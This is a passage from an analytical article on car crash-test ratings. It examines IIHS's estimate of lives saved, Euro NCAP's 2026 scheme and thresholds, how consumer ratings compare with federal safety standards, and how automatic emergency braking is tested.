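D is the number of deaths that year, E is effectiveness, G₀ is the share of good-rated vehicles in the baseline year, and G₁ is the share now. In an invented example, there are 10,000 deaths in the year, effectiveness is 0.2, and the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. The numerator is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1,600 and the denominator is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the result is about 1,950 lives.

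The division is needed because the 10,000 deaths happened in a fleet that was already safer. With no good-rated vehicles, there would have been about 12,195 deaths. With a tenth of the fleet rated good, there would have been about 11,950, which is 1,950 more than occurred.

Schumacher and her colleagues did this for each test and each year, separately for people with and without seat belts, and added up the results.

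| Test and year introduced | Effectiveness, belted | Effectiveness, unbelted | Estimated lives saved to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (40%) overlap, 1995 | 19% | 44% | 24,920 |
| Side, 2003 | 47% | 58% | 18,224 |
| Roof strength, 2009 | 19% | 36% | 1,432 |
| Driver-side small overlap, 2012 | 20% | 25% | 3,592 |
| Passenger-side small overlap, 2017 | 3% | 16% | 185 |

### Do later tests save fewer people?

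The first two tests account for almost nine-tenths of the lives saved, partly because they have had longer to take effect. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a test introduced in 2017 can have affected only part of the fleet by 2024. Effectiveness is a fairer comparison, and it doesn't decline steadily from earlier tests to later ones. The side test, introduced second, has the highest effectiveness figures, and for belted people the driver-side small overlap test is about as effective as the original frontal test.

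The method almost guaranteed a low figure for the passenger-side test, which came out at 3%. The researchers counted deaths among everyone in the front row, and most of those people were presumably drivers, whom a stronger right side barely helps. If passengers made up a fifth of the deaths, a 15% reduction in their risk would reduce the total by only 3%. Nobody has published a separate study of this test, so its effect on passengers is unknown.

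Still, some decline seems likely, because a tester that chooses its tests by the number of deaths will tend to address the biggest problems first. Instead of adding a test for a rarer crash, a tester can make an old test harder. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) noted that 93% of models from 2012 to 2014 had good side ratings, yet side impacts still caused about a quarter of vehicle occupant deaths in 2012. Mueller later cited an analysis in which lower intrusion and lower dummy readings were associated with a lower risk of death, whether or not a vehicle had crossed a rating threshold. So further improvements would probably have saved more lives in side crashes, but the rating gave manufacturers little reason to make them because nearly every vehicle had already earned a good one.

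### How far to trust the total

The effectiveness figures are not adjusted for the driver's age or sex, or the vehicle's weight. They also use deaths per registered vehicle, and Teoh and Lund had warned that such rates can credit a rating with the benefits of features that prevent crashes. To limit this, Schumacher and colleagues left out vehicles without frontal airbags and, for model years after the relevant federal rules, those without side airbags or electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. Before they separated people by belt use, the total ranged from 50,349 to 55,149 across several versions of these restrictions. That range reflects only which vehicles they counted, and they gave no confidence interval for the total.

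They argue that most of their figures are close to those of earlier studies that adjusted for drivers and vehicles. This is reasonable for the side test, but not for the small overlap test, where they found 20% and 25% and the adjusted figure was 12%. They call their estimate "slightly higher", but one would expect it to be lower, because they compared good-rated vehicles with all others, including acceptable ones, while the 12% comes from comparing good-rated vehicles with poor-rated ones only.

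The researchers' handling of seat belts may be a more serious problem. More than half of the people saved, about 26,900, were not wearing one. For the moderate overlap test the share is over two-thirds, although the dummies in that test wear belts. Strong cabins and airbags can help unbelted people, but the researchers seem to have divided the deaths by belt use and not the registered vehicles, since registration records don't show who buckles up.

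Suppose two cars protect people equally well, but 10% of people in the good-rated car go unbelted and 20% in the other do. The good-rated car will have half as many unbelted deaths per registered vehicle, so the formula will give it an effectiveness of 50% for unbelted people when the true figure is zero. The researchers did find that people in worse-rated vehicles wore belts less often. The same error would make the figures for belted people too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

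A design closer to Harless and Hoffer's would avoid much of this. According to Kahane, NHTSA first evaluates a safety technology by comparing vehicles of the same model made just before and just after the technology was added. IIHS could do something similar with models whose ratings improved after a redesign.

Another objection is that IIHS is evaluating its own test. Its staff wrote the preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and reporting that many lives were saved is good publicity for IIHS and the insurers who fund it. But IIHS has also published unimpressive results, including the 3%, and Harless and Hoffer found independently that ratings predict deaths in cars. Outsiders could check much of the work because the death records come from a government census of fatal crashes, though the software IIHS used to identify the vehicles is proprietary.

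The claim that each dollar insurers gave to IIHS returned about $900 to society deserves less trust. The researchers valued the lives saved at $538 billion and divided by the $600 million insurers had contributed. That calculation leaves out what manufacturers spent on stronger structures and better airbags, and what buyers paid for them. NHTSA, by contrast, published a separate report on the cost and weight its own standards had added to vehicles.

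Federal standards were changing over the same period. According to Schumacher and colleagues, a 2024 NHTSA report estimated that half a century of safety improvements had saved 40,348 lives in 2019, and attributed most of them to federal standards. It credited no lives to rating programmes, except for the first few years of the government's own ratings, because it had already counted the improvements that happened at the same time. IIHS replies that the timing favours its tests. For example, about 90% of the vehicles it rated already had a good rating in its side test when the government added a side pole test to its own ratings for 2012.

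Even if IIHS is right about the timing, it calculated its total by assuming that without the tests the share of good-rated vehicles would have stayed at its starting level for as long as 25 years. That is hard to believe, because Volvo was running its own small overlap tests decades before IIHS did, and other manufacturers would surely have made some improvements too. Some of the 48,352 people would probably have survived without the tests.

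## Scheduled revision of crash tests at Euro NCAP

IIHS added its small overlap and passenger-side tests after finding gaps in its existing tests. Euro NCAP also studies crash data, but it revises its tests on a timetable it publishes years ahead, so it has to re-examine them even when nobody has recently exposed a failure or complained. The timetable also gives manufacturers years to prepare.

### How the timetable works

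About every five years, Euro NCAP consults manufacturers, suppliers and researchers and publishes a strategy. The current one, *Vision 2030*, was due in 2021 but came out in November 2022 because the pandemic disrupted the discussions. It planned new rules every three years, in 2026, 2029 and 2032. The rules used to change every two years, according to RoadSafe's *Overhaul of Euro NCAP test protocols*. Euro NCAP lengthened the interval to allow more time to develop protocols and test equipment.

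Working groups turn the strategy into detailed rules. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025), which explains how test scores become star ratings, is dated June 2025, and the new rules took effect in January 2026. Manufacturers had about three years' notice of the general plan and half a year's notice of the protocol.

Some of them probably knew the details earlier. Euro NCAP's members are seven European governments and various motoring and consumer organisations, but its working groups also include other people. Ellway, Sandner and five colleagues wrote *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* on behalf of the groups that deal with crash protection. One of the seven works for Volvo Cars and another for Joyson Safety Systems, a supplier. The rest come from Euro NCAP, a German motoring club, a test laboratory, a university and a German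 government research institute. Representatives of the international firefighters' association are full members of the group on rescue after a crash, according to CTIF's *Euro NCAP’s 2026 protocol*. *Vision 2030* describes negotiations over new protocols but not who votes on the result, so it's hard to judge how much power manufacturers have.

A body that only publishes ratings can change them with less procedure than a regulator needs to change a legal requirement. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told WardsAuto that NHTSA is "hamstrung" because its decisions have to go through Congress. That explanation is too simple, since NHTSA writes its own standards under a law that Congress passed long ago.

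### How the top score moved

The first ratings, in 1997, gave a car up to four stars for protecting adults in a frontal and a side crash. Manufacturers claimed that no car could ever earn the fourth star, but a Volvo earned it five months later, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP crash tests*. Within a few years so many cars had four stars that Euro NCAP changed the scoring to make a fifth possible. The Renault Laguna was the first car to earn five stars, in June 2001.

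IIHS dropped its roof test when nearly every vehicle got the top rating, whereas Euro NCAP kept its stars and changed what a car had to do to earn them. In 2009 it also broadened what the rating covered. The AA, a British motoring organisation and founding member of Euro NCAP, recalls growing concern that manufacturers were designing only for the safety of adults inside the car. Until then, pedestrian protection had its own star rating, so a car could do badly on it and still have five stars for adult protection. The new overall rating combined the protection of adults, children and pedestrians with a fourth category for safety technology, such as electronic stability control.

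Euro NCAP kept this structure until the end of 2025 but repeatedly changed the tests and limits inside it. In *Vision 2030*, it judged that this had worked but that the scheme had grown more complicated. It also wanted a rating better suited to cars that can brake or steer to avoid a crash.

The 2026 scheme therefore follows the order of events in a crash. *Safe Driving* covers technology that supports the driver and checks that people are wearing their seat belts, and *Crash Avoidance* covers systems that intervene when a collision is close. *Crash Protection* includes the car's structure, belts and airbags, and how badly the car injures a pedestrian or cyclist it hits. *Post-Crash Safety* covers rescue, and Euro NCAP (2025) now requires, for example, that electrically powered outside door handles keep working after an impact. Each stage has a score out of 100.

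### How thresholds expose a weak score

A car needs a minimum score in every stage, and its weakest stage usually determines its star rating. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) phases in the minimum scores for the first two stages over two years. The table shows the minimum scores for five stars and the scores of an invented car.

| | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety |
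|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars in 2026 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Five stars in 2027 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Five stars in 2028 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Invented car | 75 | 48 | 96 | 90 |

Every minimum score drops by ten points for each star below five. Euro NCAP uses a weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, only for choosing the best cars of the year. The invented car's Crash Avoidance score of 48 limits it to two stars in 2026, even though its weighted average is about 82.

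Within the first three stages, however, a car can use up to five spare points from one stage to make up a shortfall in the stage next to it. Five points from Crash Protection would raise the invented car's score from 48 to 53, enough for three stars. The car couldn't use the rest of its Crash Protection surplus. The same car would get two stars if Euro NCAP assessed it in 2027.

Even if a car passes every five-star threshold, it can't get more than four stars if the protocol rates a critical body region, such as a dummy's head or chest, red in one of the physical crash tests. Without this rule, a good total for the stage could hide a dangerous result for one person.

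Under Euro NCAP's old scheme, a five-star car already needed minimum scores in all four categories, as The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* explains. *Nouveaux tests Euro NCAP 2026* (Gemelli, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it contrasts the new scheme with a past in which a good average could make up for a weak area.

### More body sizes and simulated crashes

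Thresholds don't help if manufacturers design for one dummy at one speed. A belt that holds an average man correctly at 50 km/h may press too hard on the ribs of a small, elderly woman at 35 km/h and let a very large man move too far forward at 56 km/h. According to Ellway and colleagues, manufacturers have designed belts and airbags mainly for the average-sized man because that is all the law requires.

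Since 2015, Euro NCAP had used a small female dummy in a full-width frontal test, which crashed the car into a rigid wall at 50 km/h. In 2026 it replaced that test with a 35 km/h crash into a deformable barrier. The new test has a small female dummy in the driver's seat, an average male dummy beside it and another small female dummy behind. The lower speed matters because many injuries happen in fairly mild crashes, and older people are about twice as likely to be injured as younger people. The 50 km/h offset test has an average male dummy in the driver's seat, a small female dummy beside it and two child dummies in the back.

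Crashing a new car for every combination of occupant size and speed would cost too much, so Euro NCAP also uses sled tests and computer simulations. In a sled test, engineers mount part of a car on a platform and jolt it as a crash would, without destroying a complete vehicle. The manufacturer runs two sled tests for frontal crashes, which include dummies representing a very large man as a driver and as a passenger. It then compares the measurements with the results of its computer model. If they are close enough, the model's results for other combinations count towards the score.

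The manufacturer still produces much of this evidence itself. *Vision 2030* acknowledges that such methods "require trust and cooperation with the vehicle manufacturer". Euro NCAP has a good safeguard for crashes on the side of the car away from the occupant. The manufacturer submits a set of simulated crashes, and Euro NCAP randomly picks which ones to check with physical tests. A manufacturer that doesn't know which results Euro NCAP will check has more reason to get all of them right.

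The frontal and far-side tests that use sleds and simulation together account for 20 of the 100 Crash Protection points. They make it harder to score well by tuning a car for one test condition, but a simulated dummy can have the same faults as the physical one.

Ellway and colleagues describe a fault in the dummy used for side crashes. If its arm presses on the top rib, the rib may move 40 mm instead of 20 mm, which raises the estimated risk of a chest injury from zero to 50%. Manufacturers responded by finding ways to lift the arm clear of the rib, which improves the reading but doesn't necessarily protect a person better. Euro NCAP may now score that rib differently if the manufacturer can show, partly with simulations of a human body, that the high reading comes from the dummy's design. In 2026 manufacturers must also submit human-body simulations of a frontal crash to qualify for full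 points, but the results won't affect scores until 2029 at the earliest.

### The first results under the 2026 rules

FIA Region I's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reported in July that the first two cars rated under the revised tests, the BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. In the September round, three of the four cars earned five stars with their standard equipment. In November, nine of ten cars earned five stars, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Across the three rounds, 14 of 16 cars got the top rating under what Euro NCAP had called its largest revision since 2009.

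The table lists six of the results. The September scores come from Euro NCAP (2026), and those for the other months come from two Greek outlets, 4troxoi's *Τα δύο αυτοκίνητα που διέπρεψαν στις νέες αυστηρές δοκιμές του Euro NCAP* and Ta Nea's *EuroNCAP* (2026).

| Car (standard equipment) | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW iX3 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 5 |
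| Geely E2 | 79 | 72 | 86 | 95 | 5 |
| Cupra Raval | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 4 |
| Mercedes GLE | 74 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 5 |
| Škoda Peaq | 65 | 78 | 94 | 92 | 5 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 4 |

The Cupra Raval, for example, protects people very well in a crash but falls short of the thresholds in the first two stages. The Leaf seems to have benefited from the five-point exception, since its Crash Avoidance score of 58 is below the 60 required for four stars.

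The temporary limits contribute a lot to the high share of five-star cars. Of November's nine five-star cars, only the Mercedes GLE and BMW X5 would reach the limits for 2027, based on the scores published by Ta Nea and 24 Chasa's *9 коли са отличници в последните краш тестове*. None would reach those for 2028, although the GLE would miss by one point. So the test is likely to separate cars better in later years, unless manufacturers improve their cars as fast as the limits rise. The share may also be high because manufacturers put forward their best-prepared models first.

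### What regular revision costs

Stars from different years don't mean the same thing. A rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert, so a buyer can easily find a five-star car from 2021 next to a four-star car from 2027 that may well be safer. The AA advises directly comparing only cars from the same era of testing, but someone who sees stars in an advertisement may not know when the eras changed.

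Researchers have the same problem, because Lie and Tingvall were studying the original scale when they found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer. Their result doesn't show how well a 2026 star rating predicts deaths, and it will take years of crashes to find out. The new stars also measure more than survival in a crash. For example, the Raval has fewer stars than the Geely E2 but a higher score for Crash Protection. Euro NCAP publishes the four scores separately, which helps buyers who look at more than the stars.

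Euro NCAP defends the moving scale by arguing that higher requirements have made cars significantly safer and better equipped. Ratings on a fixed scale would be easier to compare across years, but once most cars had reached the top, manufacturers would have little reason to improve them further.

Euro NCAP also gives advance notice deliberately. The tests it introduced in 2020, including a new frontal one, had long been on its roadmap, according to a press release from Thatcham Research (2020), a British research centre. Matthew Avery, the centre's director of research and a Euro NCAP board member, looked forward to working with carmakers to "drive towards strong results". Advance notice is reasonable because manufacturers need time to change a car's structure. But when they know exactly where a test will hit, they can leave other parts of the car unprotected, as happened with the RAV4's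 passenger side. For its 2029 side tests, Euro NCAP is considering choosing the side at random and varying the point of impact and the position of the seat. Manufacturers could then have years of notice without knowing the exact crash in advance.

A timetable doesn't guarantee that a test keeps up with changes in cars, either. In both the offset frontal test and the main side test, a 1,400 kg trolley represents the other car, and its barrier faces date from more than 15 years ago. The average car that Euro NCAP tested weighed 1,453 kg in 2012–2018 and 1,803 kg in 2019–2025. The frontal trolley's mass will rise to only 1,550 kg in 2029. The working group argues that this matches the average car now on the road, since many are older and lighter. It also wants to avoid rewarding cars that protect their own occupants at the expense of people in the other car.

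The industry's influence is harder to assess. Euro NCAP acknowledges in *Vision 2030* that, while negotiating its 2023 rules, it postponed several items and sometimes softened requirements to ease in new technology. It maintains that the rules would still be "insurmountable for some manufacturers". Without a record of what each side asked for, outsiders can't tell whether the changes came from sensible engineering advice or lobbying.

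The 2026 rules also let manufacturers predict their cars' crash-test readings. If the official result differs from the prediction by no more than a quarter of the width of a scoring band, Euro NCAP uses the prediction instead of the measurement. It introduced this rule to avoid arguments about random variation between tests, but a company could in principle gain points by predicting slightly better readings than it expects.

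Better-equipped cars may also cost more. Cupra sells the equipment that would give the Raval five stars as an optional pack. Euro NCAP would prefer the equipment to be standard but accepts that selling it as an option keeps the basic car affordable. It publishes both ratings so that the optional equipment doesn't inflate the basic car's rating. Manufacturers must also fit the pack to a minimum share of cars and, over time, make its features standard. To limit the cost of testing, Euro NCAP plans to drop old tests where it can as it adds new ones. In 2026 it dropped the rigid-wall test, which was already a legal requirement.

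## Consumer ratings and mandatory safety standards

A safety standard and a consumer rating can use almost the same crash but have quite different effects. A manufacturer can't sell a car that fails a standard, so the standard protects even people who have never looked up a rating. When Euro NCAP dropped its rigid-wall test in 2026, manufacturers still had to design for that crash because the law required it. But under a standard, a car that passes easily gets no more credit than one that barely passes. A rating does reward the better car, but a manufacturer can ignore a bad rating and keep selling the car.

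Standards are also hard to tighten because the penalty for failing them is so severe. A regulator that asks for more than manufacturers can deliver may force ordinary cars off the market. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to meet its automatic braking standard, partly because it feared that some vehicles would be "prohibited from sale", according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. If a rating program asks for too much, the only result is many low scores for a while. In NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the agency calls its ratings "a consumer information program, not a compliance program", and it saw no need to wait until most vehicles could pass a new test.

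### Do ratings make manufacturers build safer cars?

The case for ratings depends on buyers choosing better-rated cars, manufacturers redesigning their cars to avoid losing sales, and the new designs saving lives. Euro NCAP's first results, from February 1997, are probably the best-known example, and they support some of these steps much better than others.

The testers put seven popular small hatchbacks through a 40% overlap crash much like IIHS's. Global NCAP reports that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio earned two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, earned one. According to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, the front of the Rover's cabin caved in, and the steering column cover and ignition switch smashed into the driver's leg. The car had a driver's airbag, but the dummy's head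 missed it and hit the front pillar.

Buyers heard about these results, which caused outrage in the media, but people can see a score without understanding it. American buyers see the government's star ratings on the window stickers of new cars, yet in 2025 NHTSA was still researching what kind of rating they prefer. Manufacturers complained that the agency should have finished this research before choosing a simple pass or fail for its newest tests.

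The evidence that scores affect sales is thin. What Car? reports that the Rover 100 was soon withdrawn from sale because the results had put so many people off. But the magazine gives no sales figures, and a company may have several reasons for ending a model. Even if the magazine is right, buyers might react strongly to a result as bad as the Rover 100's one star without caring much about the difference between two stars and three. The four cars with two stars could still be sold legally.

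Manufacturers may respond anyway if they believe buyers care. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) says they covet five-star ratings. American manufacturers also asked the government to delay new ratings that year, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought ratings didn't matter.

The Volvo S40 earned four stars five months after those first results, a score manufacturers had called impossible. This is weak evidence that the rating improved the car, because five months is far too short to design a new car, and Volvo must have done nearly all of the work before the first results came out. The Renault Laguna, which earned five stars in 2001, is a more convincing example. What Car? credits its score to side curtain airbags and seat-belt load limiters, and reports that Renault was the first manufacturer to understand that the side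 test required better head protection.

American figures cover far more cars. When NHTSA added forward collision warning to its ratings in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria, and by 2023 the share was 92%. For systems that brake when a crash is imminent, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. NHTSA attributes these increases to the check marks it awards for the systems, but it has no comparison group. Sensors presumably got cheaper, and IIHS was also testing crash prevention technology, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

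Scores in the government's crash tests seem to have followed a similar path. Before NHTSA toughened those tests for model year 2011, the parts supplier TRW estimated that average ratings would fall from five stars to three, according to WardsAuto's *Falling Stars May Hinder Safety Ratings*. More recently, the National Consumers League complained in *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* that nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars. If both are right, cars improved a lot under the tougher tests. However, TRW sold safety equipment, so it had a reason to exaggerate the expected drop.

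The last link, from better scores to fewer deaths, holds reasonably well for the main car crash tests, but not for everything that raters measure. NHTSA's programme includes tests of whether a side airbag could injure someone leaning against it, for which manufacturers submit up to 30 test positions per vehicle. In August 2026 the agency proposed dropping these tests. One reason, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), is that the procedures have not shown a correlation with real-world injuries. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives a different reason, that NHTSA believes the tests have achieved their goals, but it's hard to see how the agency would know this without a correlation with injuries.

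### Roof strength, where both acted

In 2009 IIHS introduced its roof test and NHTSA published a tougher roof standard. IIHS researchers had already found that drivers of vehicles with stronger roofs had a lower risk of death, incapacitating injury or ejection in rollovers.

Schumacher and colleagues describe the federal requirement inconsistently. They call it similar to the requirement for a good rating in one place, but put it in the low range of "marginal", two grades lower, in another. The second description is more specific, so it is probably more accurate, although it also makes IIHS's test look more useful. If it is correct, IIHS had persuaded nearly every manufacturer to build roofs well above the legal minimum for strength by the time it ended the test in 2022.

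The federal standard took longer and required less roof strength, but by 2016 it applied to every new vehicle, including those from manufacturers that didn't care about ratings. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the standard. IIHS's estimate of the lives saved by its roof test compares good-rated vehicles with all others, including any with roofs too weak to meet the new standard. The standard would have forced manufacturers to strengthen those roofs anyway, so the estimate probably includes some lives that the standard saved.

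Ending the test also removed some of the pressure on manufacturers to build strong roofs. If the federal minimum is in the marginal range, a manufacturer could now make a roof weaker than IIHS used to want, perhaps to save weight, and still comply with the law. Perhaps no manufacturer has done this, but IIHS no longer publishes a roof rating that would warn buyers if one did.

The legal minimum doesn't depend on whether a rater still finds the test useful. When NHTSA changed its roof rules in 2026, it cleaned up old text and left the newer requirement in place. The government counted the change as deregulation, but it followed the introduction of updated replacement standards, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), an article from the American law firm Covington.

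### The case for making safety compulsory

In 2024 NHTSA published several reports on the effects of its safety standards from 1968 to 2019. According to Collision Repair Magazine's *Half Century Study*, the agency estimated that the standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million non-fatal injuries, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. Unlike IIHS's estimate of its own return, the cost-benefit report (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) includes what the standards added to the cost of vehicles.

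Seat belts account for about half of the lives that NHTSA estimated safety improvements had saved in 2019. Ratings alone seem unlikely to have put a belt in every seat of the cheapest cars. But belts only save people who wear them, so whatever persuaded people to buckle up also deserves some of the credit.

Credit for newer technology is harder to assign. In 2004, a year after IIHS began its side test, NHTSA proposed tougher side-impact requirements, which manufacturers met by fitting side airbags. It published the final rule in 2007 and gave manufacturers until model year 2015 to comply fully. Most vehicles that IIHS rated had a good side rating well before that deadline. Manufacturers were most likely both preparing for the rule and trying to improve their ratings.

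NHTSA credited most of the lives saved to federal standards and none to ratings after the first few years of its own programme. Leaving out ratings avoids counting the same life twice, but it doesn't show that ratings saved nobody. NHTSA was also judging its own standards, as IIHS was judging its own tests.

Law has a clearer advantage over ratings when the person at risk isn't the one buying the car. Buyers have more reason to care about the people inside a car than about a pedestrian it might hit. In Euro NCAP's first round, no car scored more than two points for pedestrian protection. Global NCAP took this to mean that manufacturers weren't designing cars with pedestrians in mind. Euro NCAP's overall rating of 2009 partly addressed this problem, because a buyer who wanted five stars for selfish reasons also got a car that was less dangerous to other people.

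In January 2026 the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, welcomed Euro NCAP's new rules but maintained that voluntary ratings "are not a substitute for legislation". It wants the European Commission to base the next revision of the EU's vehicle safety law on the new protocols. Under this arrangement, raters would show that manufacturers can already build a safety feature for the mass market, and legislators would then require it in every car.

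A rating can also improve the quality of something the law already requires. The EU has required new types of car to have speed-limit assistance since 2022, but the system is only useful if it identifies the correct limit. Euro NCAP began checking this on real roads in 2026.

In the United States, legislators or regulators may take longer to follow raters. Covington notes that a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory action.

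### Countries with weak standards

Ratings should matter most where the law requires little, because manufacturers there face little other outside pressure to protect people. Max Mosley, chairman of Global NCAP, claimed in 2017 that crash tests and consumer pressure were producing "rapid changes in levels of safety" in India, Latin America and south-east Asia. He gave no figures, and he was unlikely to be neutral because he had also been Euro NCAP's first chairman.

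A better check would be to buy the same model in a country with strict safety laws and in one with weak laws, and crash both. If the car from the country with weak laws did worse, the tester could publish the result, then buy and crash another one from that country a few years later. An improvement without any change in the law would be good evidence that the rating had worked.

Crash tests in one country can also protect buyers in another when cars sold in both share a design. Foreign 40% overlap tests probably led Toyota to protect the front passenger in the American RAV4 this way. Buyers in a country with weak laws could benefit too, but only if the manufacturer sells them cars with the same structure and airbags.

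### The US government's own ratings

NHTSA writes standards and also publishes ratings through its New Car Assessment Program. It established the programme in 1978 under a 1972 law and began frontal tests the following year. It added a side test in 1996, rollover assessments from 2000 and a side pole test in 2011. The last major upgrade applied from model year 2011, a year later than NHTSA first announced. The agency has since added several driver-assistance technologies, but its crash-test stars are still based on that upgrade.

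In late 2024 NHTSA announced more changes, partly in response to an infrastructure law. It planned to assess how badly a car injures pedestrians, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* added four driver-assistance technologies and a ten-year plan for further updates. The new assessments were to begin with model year 2026. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all the major manufacturers, asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA granted a one-year delay that September.

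Manufacturers reasonably objected to the pedestrian tests because NHTSA had not published the test procedure, so they would have had to redesign cars without knowing exactly what the tests involved. They also argued that buyers can't tell from a pass-or-fail mark which of two passing cars is better, and that such a mark gives manufacturers little reason to make small improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful but replied that buyers could still compare the number of check marks each car had earned.

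The National Consumers League was much less sympathetic. Its director of product safety, Daniel Greene, called the five-star rating "a mere participation trophy" and wanted NHTSA to update it as the law required. Both sides wanted ratings that showed larger differences between cars, but they disagreed about whether buyers should have to wait for them.

The delayed tests have now produced results. In May 2026, a later build of the 2026 Tesla Model Y became the first vehicle to pass all four new driver-assistance tests, according to CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026). The pedestrian results followed on 18 September. These tests measure what happens when artificial heads and legs strike a vehicle's hood, windshield area and bumper. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102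 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria. It doesn't report how many failed or how many the manufacturers never submitted, so the total doesn't show how demanding the tests are. Each model's pedestrian result appears in a separate box on its ratings page.

NHTSA's safety ratings aren't law, but they can still be slow to change. The agency puts proposed changes out for public comment, and manufacturers can ask for more time. When it proposed adding rear automatic braking in May 2026, manufacturers asked for a longer comment period and got another 30 days, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). IIHS, by contrast, tightened its award requirements within a year, and manufacturers still won awards for 15 more models by March 2026 than at the same point in 2025, according to WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements*.

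More delays to the government's ratings are likely. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* included newer dummies, a small female dummy in the driver's seat and the angled frontal crash that the government was already considering in 2017. In August 2026 the agency proposed delaying its updated crash-protection and overall ratings by two years, and its new crash-avoidance rating by one. According to the European Transport Safety Council, Euro NCAP's 2026 rules already require continuous eye and head tracking for five stars. PolicyRisk reports that under the revised American plan, NHTSA expects to start assessing systems that detect drowsy drivers with model year 2036.

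## Testing automatic braking and driver-assistance software

Automatic emergency braking is harder to test than a car's structure, which responds to the same impact in much the same way each time, because it depends on software. The system uses cameras, and often radar, to detect obstacles in the car's path, and it applies the brakes if it estimates that a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't braked. The result depends on what the sensors can pick out as well as on how hard the car can brake, so a car that slows for a dummy in black clothing may not slow at all for the same dummy in a reflective jacket. Manufacturers can also change the software after a tester has rated the car.

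### How a braking test works

In the current IIHS test, a technician drives towards a stationary target without touching the brake pedal. The target imitates the back of a car or a motorcycle. A GPS system, a camera and other sensors record when the car's warning sounds and how much the car slows down. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the car approaches at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h), with the target in the middle of the lane or off to one side. If a car doesn't slow down enough at the lower speeds, IIHS tests only its warning at the higher ones.

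Speed reductions, averaged over three runs, account for two-thirds of the possible points. Warnings, which must come at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, account for the rest. At 43 mph, that is about 40 metres from the target.

IIHS also runs tests with a real semitrailer, but these check only the warning, and the driver steers out of the lane to avoid a crash. A good rating therefore doesn't show that a car would brake for a truck.

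Pedestrian tests need a moving target, so AAA, an American motoring organisation, used a robotic platform to move a jointed dummy across the road in front of the car. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a force sensor on the brake pedal, which confirmed that the driver had not braked, and a microphone that detected the car's audible warning.

### Why IIHS replaced its first braking test

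IIHS designed its original automatic braking test when the technology was new. Cars approached a single car target at 12 and 25 mph. By the time IIHS ended the test in late 2022, every vehicle it tested was earning the top rating of "superior", as IIHS (2024) acknowledged when it introduced the replacement.

The old test also left out many of the most dangerous crashes. According to IIHS, its scientist David Kidd found that the struck vehicle was a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck in more than 40% of fatal rear-end crashes, but in only a small share of nonfatal ones. A test based on the most common crashes would mostly miss collisions with these vehicles.

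Kidd and his colleagues then tested five cars with "superior" ratings on a wider range of targets. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the cars gave a warning in about nine out of ten trials with the standard car target, fewer than eight out of ten with a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of large trailer, and about seven out of ten with motorcycle targets. Motorcycles are hard to detect because they are narrow. In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, Kidd suggested that the dimensions of large vehicles confuse the algorithms, even though their size should make them easier to detect.

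The cars did about equally well with IIHS's standard imitation car and with most of the other targets, including a real sedan, SUV and pickup, but they did worse with motorcycles and very large vehicles. The results for ordinary vehicles show that manufacturers had not simply taught their systems to recognise the imitation car.

The new test again distinguished between cars. Of the first ten small SUVs, one earned a good rating, two acceptable, three marginal and four poor. The Subaru Forester, the only good one, avoided the car target at every speed. It also avoided the motorcycle target at 31 and 37 mph, but at 43 mph it slowed by an average of 30 mph before hitting it. The Chevrolet Equinox barely slowed for the motorcycle. The lower ratings reflected a harder test rather than worse cars. IIHS noted that even a marginal rating now required better performance than "superior" had under the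 old test.

Less than a year later, 22 of the next 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The motorcycle was still the most common problem. Every system rated acceptable failed to avoid it at 43 mph, and some cars hit it at more than 25 mph. IIHS reported that by March 2026, more than 77% of the 2026 models tested had earned at least an acceptable rating.

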